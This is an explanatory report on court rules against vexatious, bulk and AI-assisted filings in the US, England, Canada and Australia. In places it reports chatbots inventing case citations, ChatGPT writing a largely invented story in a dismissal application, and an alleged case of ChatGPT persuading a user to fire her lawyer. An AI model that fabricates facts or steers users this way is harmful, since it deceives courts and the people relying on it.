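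The same part of the ADA remains one of the most attractive to serial litigants, according to Koya (2026). AI would make it easier to vary the wording of 223 complaints, so a judge may no longer be able to detect a firm by identical typing errors and would then have to compare the facts.

### California's numerical rule

California's legislature defined "vexatious litigant" in section 391 of the Code of Civil Procedure. A person qualifies if, within seven years, she has pursued, without a lawyer, at least five cases that she lost or let sit for two years without good reason. Small claims cases don't count. The San Joaquin County Superior Court's *Vexatious Litigants* lists three other grounds: repeatedly relitigating a lost case, repeatedly filing meritless papers or using delaying tactics in any case, and having already been declared vexatious in a similar dispute.

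Courts apply the five-loss minimum strictly. Four losses are too few, and five are not enough if a lawyer represented the plaintiff in one of them, according to the Daily Journal's *Handling vexatious litigants*. In *Ingraham v. Gonzalez* (2026), the California Court of Appeal counted seven appeals or similar petitions that one man had lost and gave him 15 days to explain why it should not declare him vexatious.

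The vexatious-litigant label allows two remedies. If the plaintiff has no reasonable probability of winning a pending case, the defendant can ask the judge to make her deposit money as security, and the judge dismisses the case if she doesn't. A court can also bar her from filing new cases without a lawyer unless the presiding judge finds that the case has merit and isn't meant to harass or delay.

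*Shalant v. Girardi* (2011) exposed a gap in California's vexatious-litigant rules. Joseph Shalant, a disbarred lawyer under a pre-filing order, hired a lawyer to file a suit over legal fees and continued alone after the lawyer withdrew. The California Supreme Court held that he had not violated the order, because it applied only to filing a new case without a lawyer. The defendants could still ask the court to make him post security.

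California's attorney general proposed the pre-filing rule in 1990, complaining that the office spent "substantial amounts of time" defending unmeritorious suits. The complaint may have been fair, but the state's lawyers were helping to write rules about who could sue the state. Galanter had described this ability to shape the rules as an advantage of repeat players.

### Civil restraint orders in England and Wales

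Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 3C*, an English judge who dismisses a claim or application as "totally without merit" must record that fact in the dismissal order and consider making a civil restraint order. Civil restraint orders can be limited, extended or general, and all three types require the litigant to get permission from a named judge before filing.

A limited civil restraint order covers only the existing case and requires two or more meritless applications, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Civil restraint orders*. An extended order covers related disputes in the courts it names. It requires at least three meritless claims or applications, according to the New Law Journal's *Practice* (2017), which reports on a property lease dispute. An extended order lasts three years, and a judge can renew it for three more, according to Oliver Elliot's *What Is A Civil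 Restraint Order?*. A general order covers every kind of claim in the courts it names.

| | Federal courts in the West | California state courts | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | A record of frivolous or harassing filings, with no fixed number | Five lost or stalled cases in seven years, or repeated meritless filings | Two meritless applications in one case, or three claims or applications in all |
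| Can apply to a party with a lawyer | Yes | Only if the party earned the label without one | Yes |
| How to file afterward | With permission | With permission or through a lawyer | With permission |

The English rule can work much faster because it counts applications as well as cases, so the tenant could face a limited order during her first lawsuit. The rule can also apply to companies. In Estates Gazette's *JL Homes Ltd v Mortgage Express and others*, a lender and the receivers it had appointed asked for an extended order against a property company.

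Public bodies also ask for these orders. Kitzinger (2026) describes a case in the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who lack the mental capacity to make them. The judge refused a restraint order that would have spared the local authority frequent litigation and left it more time for people with "genuine grievances." A council could easily regard a persistent critic as vexatious, so a judge has to examine the critic's claims separately from the council's frustration.

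### Orders against AI-assisted filers in 2026

On November 18, 2026, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal restricted filings by a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction. He had filed more than 70 documents with a trial court since April 2025, many of them written with AI. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that the judges told the clerk to reject anything else he files unless a Florida lawyer in good standing signs it. The judges wrote that "abusive AI filing poses a serious threat" to the administration of justice.

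The court had imposed a similar ban in May on someone who used AI to write filings with misleading arguments and false citations. Perez (2026) reports in *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI* that the judges rejected the idea that disability law entitled the filer to use AI. RumbergerKirk's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong* describes an order in which another Florida appeals court dismissed a man's appeals and barred him from filing without a lawyer, but only in matters related to the same probate dispute.

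In 2026, the Florida Supreme Court imposed this restriction on a man who had filed fifteen petitions or notices, and limited the ban to two lower-court cases. His case did not involve AI, and Florida's courts did not create the restriction for AI.

A lawyer-signature rule is harsher than a permission rule for anyone who can't afford a lawyer. Under a federal pre-filing order, the tenant could show a judge that her new claim is sound. In Florida, she would have to find a lawyer willing to sign it. Lawyers risk sanctions for signing a bad filing, so few would sign a small claim for someone a court has just called abusive.

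Lawyers who submit similar material don't usually lose the right to file. A Florida appeals court asked a lawyer to explain filings it had called "AI slop," and she sent 82 pages. The court then referred her to the Florida Bar for possible discipline (Colliander, 2026, *Domstol sågade advokatens ”AI-skräp*). This difference in treatment is partly reasonable, because a bar can suspend a lawyer but has no authority over a tenant.

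In Minnesota, a man sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge for $275,000 in a handwritten complaint. A federal court dismissed it in less than a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later, he returned with a typed complaint he had prepared with ChatGPT and Claude, along with 50 other filings, including a "case law synthesis." TechSpot, retelling a New York Times article, reports that the court had to read and record every filing before dismissing the case again. Judge Schiltz then ordered that any further filings would be "shredded without any additional notice."

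That warning protects the clerks, but it came after the 50 filings. It also makes it hard to bring a later request that has merit. Courts have more freedom to refuse papers in a closed case than to refuse a new lawsuit. A ban on all new suits would be too broad under *De Long*, though that decision doesn't bind courts in Minnesota.

The British Columbia Court of Appeal took a milder approach in October. After a man without a lawyer told Justice Susan Griffin that he had used AI to prepare his submissions, she wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" for irrelevant AI-generated arguments and won't always have time to explain why an argument is baseless. Mach (2026), in *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*, notes that the judge identified no specific AI errors in the case. Griffin's warning, which imposed no ban, suggests that judges may limit their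 attention informally by giving shorter reasons, which leaves a litigant less to challenge than a formal order would.

Other Canadian judges have gone further. *Federal Court bars vexatious litigant over numerous proceedings, AI submissions* (Khan, 2026) reports that in April the Federal Court barred a man from starting or continuing cases without permission because of his repeated complaints, court actions and "AI-tainted filings." The judges in these cases relied on conduct that would have caused trouble even without AI, such as repetition, falsehood or volume, so their reasoning would not apply to a person who used AI to write one accurate complaint.

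### Why the rules act late

A rule that counts past losses can't stop someone's first bad lawsuit. Cohen-Sasson found that about four in five AI-flagged complaints came from plaintiffs appearing in the sample for the first time, so such a rule probably wouldn't apply to most people who use AI to sue.

Suppose 1,000 people each bring one weak case, and ten others bring 20 each, for a total of 1,200. A rule that takes effect after five losses would prevent at most 15 cases from each of the ten frequent filers, or 150 cases in all, about 12 percent of the total. The rule would prevent even fewer if people could file cases faster than courts decide them. Someone who files a new case each month and loses each one after six months will have filed ten by the time she loses her fifth.

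The rule would still help the people those ten keep suing. Nippon, an insurer, says it spent $300,000 in legal fees responding to one woman's AI-generated filings. It has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT practiced law without a license, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Futurism. If Nippon's account is right, an order after the second meritless motion could have saved it much of that money.

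Counting documents instead of cases, as English courts do, would let the rules take effect sooner. It could also penalize people who write badly or misunderstand procedure. A tenant who files three unnecessary motions because a chatbot recommended them may need an explanation of the rules more than an order. The law firm DWF's *AI litigants in person and the rise of legal spam*, which gives advice on AI-assisted opponents in England, recommends clear, accessible letters first and reserves restraint orders for more serious cases.

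A quick ruling can also undermine the steps that protect the litigant. In a case before a Florida District Court of Appeal (2025), the defendants had asked a trial judge to declare the plaintiff vexatious. About nine minutes after the plaintiff filed a response, the judge dismissed the case and barred the plaintiff from filing new ones without a lawyer. A judge could read a short response in that time, but could not review a history of lawsuits.

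### Represented companies

California's count of lost cases can almost never apply to a company, because it includes only cases that a party conducted without a lawyer. Companies generally must use a lawyer except in small claims court, and small claims cases don't count. A debt buyer could lose 5,000 contested cases in a year without meeting the definition. *Molski* shows that federal courts can restrict a bulk filer who has a lawyer, but the filer would have to be making false claims and someone would have to notice. Most debt suits are in state courts, and most of the debts are probably real.

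Courts rely mainly on other rules to control parties who have lawyers. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a filing certifies that its purpose is proper, that its legal arguments are at least reasonable, and that its factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to gain it. A judge can penalize the lawyer, the law firm or the client for a violation. Most states have a similar rule.

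If the landlord's lawyers file a baseless motion, the tenant must send them a separate sanctions motion and wait 21 days before she can ask the judge to punish them. If they withdraw the baseless motion by then, she can't file hers, and she has done the work for nothing. The waiting period gets rid of bad filings with little effort, but it also lets a company file many doubtful ones and withdraw only those that someone challenges. A judge can act without a request, though an overloaded judge is less likely to. Rule 11 also doesn't cover discovery, which has its own certification rule.

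A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, makes lawyers personally pay the extra costs they cause if they multiply the proceedings in a case "unreasonably and vexatiously." It applies to the lawyer, not to the client who may have demanded the tactics. Some appeals courts require proof of bad faith, while others accept reckless conduct. Several have held that an initial complaint can't violate the statute, because starting a case doesn't multiply its proceedings. The statute therefore mostly doesn't cover a firm that files one short complaint in each of 10,000 cases, although it might cover a firm that files 14 motions in the tenant's case.

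The sham-litigation exception comes from antitrust law. The Constitution protects the right to petition the government, including its courts, so a company normally isn't liable under antitrust law for suing a competitor. A sham suit loses that protection. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a suit is a sham only if no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win it and the plaintiff is using the process itself to interfere with a competitor. Columbia had lost a copyright suit against a hotel operator that rented movies to guests, but the Court found that the suit wasn't a sham because it had a reasonable basis.

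Some appeals courts apply an easier test to a series of suits. They ask whether the company filed them as a policy, without regard to merit and in order to harass. In one Ninth Circuit case, unions had brought 29 actions against an employer's contractor and won more than half, which defeated the claim that the series was a sham. This test could suit AI-scaled filing, but it works poorly when opponents don't respond. A debt buyer that wins 70 percent of its cases by default looks successful even if nobody checked whether its claims were true. The sham exception also only removes a defense, so the victim still has to prove an antitrust violation or another legal wrong, which a tenant or debtor can seldom do.

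Even a forceful finding may not restrict a powerful plaintiff. In July 2026 a federal judge found that President Trump had sued the Internal Revenue Service for an "improper purpose" and referred one of his lawyers for discipline, according to *Judge rips Trump's IRS lawsuit, refers his lawyer for disciplinary action* (Viviani, 2026). Discipline may deter that lawyer, but a wealthy client can hire another. Anti-SLAPP laws can make such a client pay, but only for suits that target protected speech or similar activity.

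### What happened when Congress restricted prisoners' suits

The largest experiment in restricting access to American courts began with the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996. Prisoners had filed about 40,000 federal civil suits in 1995, nearly a fifth of all federal civil cases and almost all without lawyers. State attorneys general, who defended many of these suits, circulated lists of silly ones. In the best known, a prisoner supposedly sued because he got the wrong kind of peanut butter. Jon Newman, a federal appeals judge, looked up the case and found that the man had returned the jar and was suing because the prison had never refunded his $2.50.

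The act affects first-time filers as well as repeat ones. A prisoner must complete the prison's internal complaint process before suing, and must eventually pay the full filing fee even if he is poor. The fee is now $350 for a prisoner who pays in installments, generally at 20 percent of his monthly income. A prisoner who receives $20 a month would pay $4 a month for more than seven years. The act also limits what his lawyer can recover from the other side and bars damages for emotional harm unless he also suffered a physical injury or certain kinds of sexual abuse.

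Under the three-strikes rule, a prisoner gets a strike when a judge dismisses his suit or appeal as frivolous or malicious, or for failing to state a valid claim. After three strikes, he must pay the whole filing fee in advance unless he is in imminent danger of serious physical injury. The rule requires no finding of harassment. Strikes never expire, unlike the losses counted in California, and the rule covers every kind of federal civil suit, so three bad complaints about prison food could keep a poor prisoner from bringing a strong religious discrimination claim 20 years later. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that a dismissal can count as a strike even if the prisoner is free to correct the claim and file it again.

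Margo Schlanger, a law professor who studies prison litigation, found in *Inmate Litigation* (2003) that prisoners filed 43 percent fewer suits in 2001 than in 1995, although the number of people behind bars had grown by 23 percent. Suits per prisoner therefore fell by about 54 percent. Most of the drop came soon after the act took effect, so the act probably caused it. Because its provisions all began at about the same time, the totals can't show whether the fee, the complaint process or the strikes mattered most.

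Schlanger found that success rates did not rise after the act, though they should have if it had mainly removed hopeless claims. If 150 of every 1,000 suits are good, for example, removing 430 bad ones would raise the share of good suits from 15 percent to 26 percent. In a 2008 article with Giovanna Shay, she reported that judges were dismissing more of the remaining cases and fewer were settling.

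That is fairly strong evidence that the act blocked or defeated good claims too. Win rates can mislead, and plaintiffs' success had also fallen in other kinds of civil cases, but Lahav and Siegelman found that most of that fall came before 1996. The act's rules offer a more direct explanation. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that a prisoner who misses a deadline in the prison's complaint process generally loses the right to sue. The deadline in that California case was 15 working days. A judge can dismiss a true claim of a beating because of a missed deadline, without deciding whether the beating happened.

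A filing fee selects claims by size as well as strength. Suppose guards destroy $200 worth of a prisoner's belongings and he has a 60 percent chance of winning. His expected award is $120, but he has a 40 percent chance of losing the $350 fee, an expected loss of $140, so he would do better not to sue. By the same calculation, a prisoner with a 2 percent chance of winning $50,000 would expect to gain $657. The fee would therefore deter the stronger claim but not the weaker one.

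## Fees, filing limits, disclosure rules and sanctions

The fee that Congress imposed on prisoners in 1996 applied whether or not they had abused the courts. Courts can also restrain filings in general by limiting pages and motions, making people disclose their use of AI, checking citations automatically, or punishing mistakes.

### Filing fees

Like the prisoners' fee, a flat fee for everyone would mainly deter people with small claims. Suppose a state court is considering raising its filing fee from $50 to $300. A tenant has a 60 percent chance of recovering a $400 deposit, and an angry customer has a 3 percent chance of winning $20,000. A debt buyer has 10,000 overdue accounts averaging $2,000. As in the earlier example, it collects an average of 21 percent of what it sues for, and it spends $80 per case on top of the filing fee.

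| Average gain per suit | $50 fee | $300 fee | $50 for a filer's first 100 suits each year, then $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | $190 | −$60 | $190 |
| Angry customer | $550 | $300 | $550 |
| Debt buyer | $290 | $40 | −$60 after the first 100 |

The $300 fee stops only the tenant, who has a good claim. The debt buyer still makes $400,000 from its 10,000 suits, and it can usually add the fee to each judgment, so some debtors would pay it. Courts waive fees for the poorest plaintiffs, but a tenant who earns slightly too much for a waiver would pay in full.

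A fee that rises with the number of suits affects the debt buyer instead. Once the fee reaches $400 per case, the smallest balance worth suing over rises from $619 to about $2,290. The company might split its accounts among subsidiaries to avoid the higher fee, so the court would have to count related companies together. Creditors could fairly object that most of the debts are real and that lenders would pass the cost on to borrowers.

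A refundable fee discourages weak claims more than strong ones. If the court refunds a $300 fee to anyone whose claim survives an early review, a plaintiff whose claim has a 90 percent chance of surviving expects to lose $30, while one whose claim has a 10 percent chance expects to lose $270. But a tenant must still find $300 at the start, and the fee deters only people who know their claims are weak. A debt buyer that wins by default would also get its money back unless a judge first checked its proof of the debt.

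Courts could also charge for motions. Suppose each side's first two motions are free, the third costs $100, and the price then doubles each time. Six motions would total $1,500 and fourteen would total $409,500. A landlord's lawyers would stop long before the fourteenth, though they might combine several motions in one long document. The tenant would need a refund when she won. Otherwise, she would be paying to make the landlord hand over records it should already have produced.

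Britain's experience with employment tribunals suggests that high fees are a poor way to remove weak claims. From 2013, workers had to pay up to £1,200 to take a claim to a hearing. Claims fell by about two-thirds, and the share that succeeded fell rather than rose. The UK Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017 because they kept people from enforcing their rights.

### Page limits, motion limits and permission to file

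A page limit can help the weaker side. In the contest model, when each page costs the tenant $10 and the landlord company $2, the company writes 83 of the 100 pages and the tenant has a one-in-six chance of winning. With a limit of 25 pages per side, both write all 25, her chance rises to one-half, and the judge has 50 pages to read instead of 100.

The company could use the savings to improve its pages. If extra research made each page twice as persuasive, the tenant's chance would fall to one-third, which is still twice what it was without the limit. The company could also move material into exhibits or file more motions, so a page limit works best with a limit on motions.

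Page limits used to burden people without lawyers because short documents were harder to write than long ones. AI can now cut a 60-page draft to 25 pages in a minute, although a tenant without a lawyer may not notice if it drops her best fact. Courts also have to enforce the limits. Federal appeals courts generally allow about 13,000 words for a main brief, far less than the 456 pages the plaintiff in the Verisign case filed.

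Limits on the number of motions are riskier for the party that lacks information. A tenant may need three motions to get repair records from a company that keeps withholding them, while the company may need none. Some federal judges instead ask for a short letter before a party files certain motions, so the judge can talk the party out of a hopeless motion after reading three pages instead of thirty.

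The strictest limit is to make everyone ask permission to sue. In England, a person who challenges a government decision through judicial review needs a judge's permission to go beyond the first stage. The judge reads the papers and decides whether the claim is arguable. This spares public bodies the cost of fighting hopeless claims, but it also gives a well-staffed government department an early chance to persuade a busy judge to end an unusual one.

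### Whether disclosure changes what a judge does

American courts disagree about whether people should have to disclose their use of AI. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, the Northern District of Texas requires anyone who files an AI-assisted document to say so on the first page, while New York's state court system discourages such rules. The institute counts 38 states in which courts or bar associations have issued some kind of AI policy.

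Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* describes a range of court rules on generative AI. Some trial courts ban using it to prepare filings. Others require people to disclose its use and certify that they have checked the result. Under the Illinois Supreme Court's policy, courts should not require disclosure, but lawyers and self-represented people are responsible for whatever they file.

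One Texas court requires every filer, including people without lawyers, to certify that a Texas lawyer has checked all AI-generated material against traditional sources. A large company's lawyers can sign that quickly, but a tenant who used a chatbot because she couldn't afford a lawyer would have to hire one to comply.

An AI-use disclosure is useful to a judge only if it helps her decide which briefs to check. Suppose 40 of 100 briefs involved AI, and five of those 40 cite an invented case. Careful users tend to disclose more often than careless ones, so 30 briefs carry a disclosure, including two of the five with invented cases. If the judge checks only those 30, she misses the other three. She can find all five by checking all 100 briefs, but she doesn't need disclosures to do that.

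The label will also become less informative as AI spreads. Joe Patrice, a legal journalist who spoke to Kaste, expects AI to become so common in lawyers' software that an honest lawyer would have to label everything. The R Street Institute adds that lawyers already have a duty to file accurate papers, and that tracking each judge's rules could cancel some of the time AI saves.

A disclosure form that asks whether the filer checked every citation may prompt someone to check, and a false answer is easier to punish than an honest mistake. But nobody seems to have measured whether courts with disclosure rules receive fewer citations to invented cases. Judges may also be more skeptical of a tenant's complaint labeled as AI-assisted than of an unlabeled one of the same quality.

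The argument for disclosure is stronger for AI-altered evidence than for AI-written briefs. A judge can check a legal argument by reading the cases it cites, but she can't tell by listening that software has changed a recording. The superior court in Cabarrus County, North Carolina, does not ask parties whether they used AI to write a brief, but it requires them to disclose AI-generated or AI-altered evidence, generally 90 days before trial. That gives the other side time to hire an expert and the judge time to decide whether to admit the evidence.

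### What automated citation checkers catch

Judges could use software to check whether a brief is reliable. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson began by measuring how often free versions of ChatGPT invent cases. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, got 6.57 percent of its citations wrong, more than some earlier versions. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would have about a three-in-four chance of containing at least one false one. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the current rate may be different.

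An automated checker first finds each citation, which usually gives the case's name and the volume and page where the decision begins. It looks up the volume and page in a database and compares the name listed there with the one cited. It then searches the decision for any quoted words and assesses whether the decision supports the argument. The lookup needs only an index of cases, but the later steps need the full text.

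To test such checkers, Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common. The best result came from GPT-5 working as an agent, able to search legal databases and the web repeatedly before answering. It caught 82.8 percent of the errors, nearly 20 percentage points more than it did without searching.

| Type of error | Share caught by the GPT-5 agent |
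|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the argument | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The score for page numbers was low because free databases often leave out the official page numbers, so the agent had nothing to compare. Large law firms pay for databases that include them. In Canada, people without lawyers can look up most decisions for free on CanLII, but CanLII doesn't allow AI agents to search it.

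A checker's usefulness also depends on how often it flags correct citations. Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs with 20 citations each, and 200 of the 20,000 citations (1 percent) are wrong. A checker that catches 83 percent of errors would find 166 of them. If it also flagged 5 percent of the correct citations, it would raise 990 false alarms. Clerks would have to look into all 1,156 flags, and only about one in seven would be a real error.

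Even a real error may be innocent, so a court that automatically rejected every flagged brief would punish lawyers for typing errors. The GPT-5 agent found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, including a case cited to volume 216 instead of volume 276.

A citation checker can't verify that the mold was in the bedroom, and checking the cited cases doesn't reveal an important one that the lawyer left out. A well-funded party could easily pass the check because its lawyers can run the same software before filing. The tenant could do the same if courts gave her free access, which would help her more than a rejection notice afterward.

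### Why penalties have not stopped the errors

In March 2026, a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs for AI-generated errors, which may be a record. Most penalties are much smaller. In a well-known case the year before, the lawyers for Mike Lindell, the chief executive of MyPillow, paid $3,000 each. Courts continued to see such cases, and Damien Charlotin told Kaste about a day when ten different courts ruled on AI errors.

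A small penalty may cost a lawyer less than the checking it is meant to encourage. Suppose checking a brief takes five hours, worth $1,500 to the lawyer. The lawyer has a good research tool, so an unchecked brief has only a 10 percent chance of containing an invented case, and there is a 50 percent chance that anyone notices it. If the penalty is $3,000, skipping the check costs an average of $150. The penalty would have to exceed $30,000 before checking saved the lawyer money. Public embarrassment and the risk of losing a license also discourage lawyers from skipping the check, but they don't affect those who wrongly believe their software is reliable.

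Penalties may be having an effect despite the rise in cases. Many more lawyers use AI than two years ago, so the share of them who submit invented cases could be falling while the total grows. Nobody can calculate that share without knowing how many filings involve AI.

Fines also work poorly against people without lawyers, because someone with no money or property can ignore a $5,000 fine that could ruin a tenant who made one mistake. Strom reports that by March 2026 American courts had fined at least 24 people without lawyers over their use of AI, more than half of them since December 2025.

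For a bulk filer, one penalty of $109,700 spread over 10,000 lawsuits comes to about $11 per lawsuit. But a bulk filer would rarely face such a penalty, because a standard debt complaint cites few cases and a template needs checking only once. These sanctions punish false statements, so they do not limit accurate filings, even when there are thousands of them.

### Rules for the chatbots

Legislators could regulate the companies that make generative AI tools. According to Strom, New York legislators were considering a bill in March 2026 that would ban these tools from giving legal advice and let people sue the owners for violations.

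Such a ban could prevent some harm. Nippon's suit against OpenAI, filed in federal court in Illinois, alleges that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled.

But the ban would hurt tenants more than landlords, whose lawyers could continue to use AI under their own licenses. The line between advice and information is also hard to draw. A chatbot that explains the law on mold gives information, but it may be giving advice once a tenant describes the mold in her own bedroom. A cautious company would have its chatbot refuse both kinds of question. People could still download a model and run it on their own computers, where the law would be almost impossible to enforce.

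U.S. regulators have already used ordinary consumer law against DoNotPay, which advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer." The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 it finalized an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. This approach punishes false advertising and leaves companies free to offer legal help that works.

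Liu and colleagues propose that AI companies build citation checks into their free products, send important legal questions to better models, and have weak models decline to answer them. This would particularly help people who can't pay for the best version. A law could also make a company liable for invented cases without banning legal advice, though the company might again choose to say nothing about law.

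### Australia's Fair Work Commission

Australia's national workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, has perhaps tried more of these measures at once than any other body. A dismissed worker can file an unfair dismissal claim there within 21 days if she has worked for the employer long enough. If she hasn't, she may still bring a "general protections" claim, for example by alleging that the employer fired her for a discriminatory reason.

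Until about 2023, the commission received a little over 30,000 applications of all kinds each year. It received 40,190 in the year to June 2024 and 44,075 the following year, according to Dynamic Business' *AI-written Fair Work claims are surging. Small businesses are paying the price*. The commission projected between 50,000 and 55,000 for the year to June 2026.

#### How much of the rise is due to AI

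The commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, blames AI. He gave his reasons in a speech in February 2026 and again in March in *Exposure draft of the Commission’s Guidance Note* (2026). Dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the labor market, but that link broke at about the time chatbots became popular. Many applications also contain language typical of AI. According to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, he told his audience that AI was "the only reasonable inference which can be drawn."

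Hatcher also tried it himself, telling ChatGPT that he had lost his job and giving it a few facts. In less than ten minutes it wrote an application and a witness statement containing what he called "a substantially-invented story." It also suggested he could expect between $15,000 and $40,000 in compensation. Hatcher said a tool improves access to justice when a dismissed worker can use it to learn about the commission and its 21-day deadline, but he was less sure about one that invents facts to support a weak claim.

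The commission then paid for research on its users. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that about 40 percent of surveyed applicants said they had used AI, and that commission members guessed the share was closer to half. Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) lists three ways the research found AI was adding to the volume of claims. AI steered people who couldn't claim unfair dismissal toward general protections claims, made the process less daunting for people who would once have given up, and made applicants more confident by assessing their chances.

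These figures allow a rough test of Hatcher's conclusion that AI is the main cause of the rise. If applications grew by 70 percent, the increase makes up about 41 percent of current applications. With 40 percent of applicants using AI, it could explain the whole rise only if almost none of them would have applied without it. It could explain more than half of the rise if just over half of them would not have applied otherwise. AI may therefore be the main cause, but other causes probably contributed. The test is crude because the survey covered only dismissal cases, while the 70 percent figure covers every kind of application.

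The timing also points to other causes. Nearly half of the projected rise had happened by June 2024, when AI text was still rare in American federal complaints. The workplace minister, Rishworth (2026), blames both AI and paid agents, who are nonlawyers representing workers for a fee. The agents could themselves be using AI to take on more clients.

#### The strain on the commission

By March 2026 the commission was processing only 57 percent of new applications within three working days, against a target of 90 percent. Its general manager gave this figure in an email included in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *FOI documents for release*, and reported that members had 45 percent more open cases than a year earlier. For the first time in many years, the commission also missed its target of issuing 90 percent of decisions within 12 weeks.

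A funding cut made this worse. The commission has to reduce its budget by about 11 percent while handling 75 percent more work than three years ago, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). Together, those changes would leave it with roughly half as much money per case. The cut would have caused delays even without AI.

#### What the commission and Parliament changed

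The commission first changed its own procedures. According to HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?*, it rewrote the general protections form so that workers must explain what the employer did wrong, and added an online questionnaire about eligibility. It can now dismiss hopeless late applications without asking the employer to respond. In a pilot program, staff contact both sides within about 14 days and try to settle the dispute informally. McNamara (2026) reports in *AI, admin, and accessibility* that the commission has also moved unfair dismissal applications online.

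Parliament passed a law on June 30, 2026, that gave the commission more powers. According to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Building Cooperative Workplaces reforms* (2026), the commission can now decide some cases from written documents if both sides agree. If it dismisses a person's application as frivolous, vexatious or hopeless, it can also order them to ask permission before applying again. A single dismissal is enough, compared with the usual five losses in California. The commission must let the person argue against the order before making it.

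The same law also removed a burden unrelated to AI. After a 2020 court decision, the commission had to hold a hearing whenever an employer claimed that a worker had not been dismissed. It decided about 1,400 such disputes between July 2023 and December 2025. The commission can now go straight to mediation, which may save more work than any rule about AI.

The AI rules took effect on October 20, 2026. Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document must say so, explain how they used it, and state that a person has checked the facts and citations. Witness statements must reflect the witness's own knowledge and words. Lawyers and other professional representatives must link to every case they cite, so the commission can confirm in seconds that it exists. *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) notes that the same rules apply to employers. The commission can ignore a document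 that breaks the rules, order the person who filed it to pay the other side's costs, or dismiss the case.

*FWC's guidance note forces applicants to 'stand behind' AI* (McNamara, 2026) reports that Ian Neil, a senior barrister, praised the rules but doubted that many applicants know enough law to do the checking. Some applicants can use AI well, though. In September, *Landmark AI victory in Fair Work Commission* (McNamara, 2026) described a casual employment dispute that someone won with AI's help.

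The law firm Gadens objects in *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission* that the rules address the quality of filings and not their number, and it says the same of the similar disclosure rule in Australia's Federal Court. A worker with a weak claim can disclose that she used a chatbot, check her facts and still apply. The rules might discourage a few people who realize while checking that they have no case, but they have been in force for less than two months, which is too short to tell.

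The commission's shorter settlement conferences will probably reduce its workload more directly. In general protections cases, staff now end a conference as soon as the employer refuses to make an offer, and some last only five minutes. The commission can't decide these cases unless both sides agree to arbitration. A worker whose employer won't settle or arbitrate must therefore go to court or drop the claim, and an employer with a legal department has the resources to refuse every time.

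## AI tools, evidence checks and legal help run by courts

Fees, filing limits and penalties are meant to reduce how much work reaches a judge. Courts can also check one-sided claims more carefully, help people respond to lawsuits, or add judges and give them better tools.

### Proof-of-debt laws

Because debt suits often go unanswered, many states require proof even when nobody contests the claim. By December 2023, 27 jurisdictions required some plaintiffs to give the court specific information about the debt, according to LawAtlas (2024).

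Two more laws, both based on the same model act, passed in 2026. The Washington State Legislature's *Uniform Consumer Debt Default Judgments Act* (2026) covers suits filed from January 1, 2027, and the Code of Virginia's *Uniform Consumer Debt Default Judgments Act* takes effect that July. Both require the complaint to itemize the amount claimed, give the date of the last payment, and show that the deadline for suing has not passed. The company must attach a record of the debt, such as a signed agreement, and a debt buyer must also document its right to collect. The defendant must receive a notice explaining what happens if she does nothing.

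Washington's law is stricter about ownership. If several companies have owned the debt, the buyer must attach the paperwork for every sale, back to the original lender. A debt buyer that breaks the rules also violates the state's consumer protection law.

The two laws are weaker than the Pew Charitable Trusts suggest. Pew says they compel courts to confirm that the documents are accurate and authentic. Both allow a default judgment only if the complaint meets the requirements, but neither sets out a procedure for checking the documents. Under Washington's law, a court "may deny" a request that breaks the rules, which leaves it unclear whether the court must.

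Connecticut's experience suggests this omission matters. *More Paper in Connecticut* (Aneja, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) examined 88 randomly chosen small claims suits that debt buyers filed in 2021 and 2022. None met all the state's documentation rules, and all but one lacked a copy of the contract. The debt buyers still won default judgments in most of them.

California's law made more difference. It took effect in 2014 and covers debt buyers but not original lenders, so Aneja, Byeon and colleagues (2024) could compare the two groups before and after the law. Their paper, *More Paper in California*, covers 1.6 million cases. Relative to original lenders, debt buyers' default judgment rate fell by seven percentage points, and their cases took ten weeks longer to reach judgment. Neither the number of suits nor the share of defendants who responded, which averaged 8 percent, changed significantly.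 A 2020 study cited in the paper found that courts had granted almost one in four default judgments without the minimum documents.

The evidence from Minnesota is less direct. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *Minnesota Consumer Debt Litigation* (2023) reports that 82 percent of debt cases in the state's district courts end in default. Judges in those cases hear from only one side, but they may still check the evidence carefully. Slides from the Hennepin County Law Library (2025) recommend that courts adopt a standard way to review debt documents and that defendants receive those documents along with the lawsuit.

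The Connecticut researchers propose a second check when a company asks to collect on a judgment. A judge would review the documents before anyone took money from the debtor's account. This would catch some errors missed the first time, and the court would not have to reopen judgments that nobody is trying to collect.

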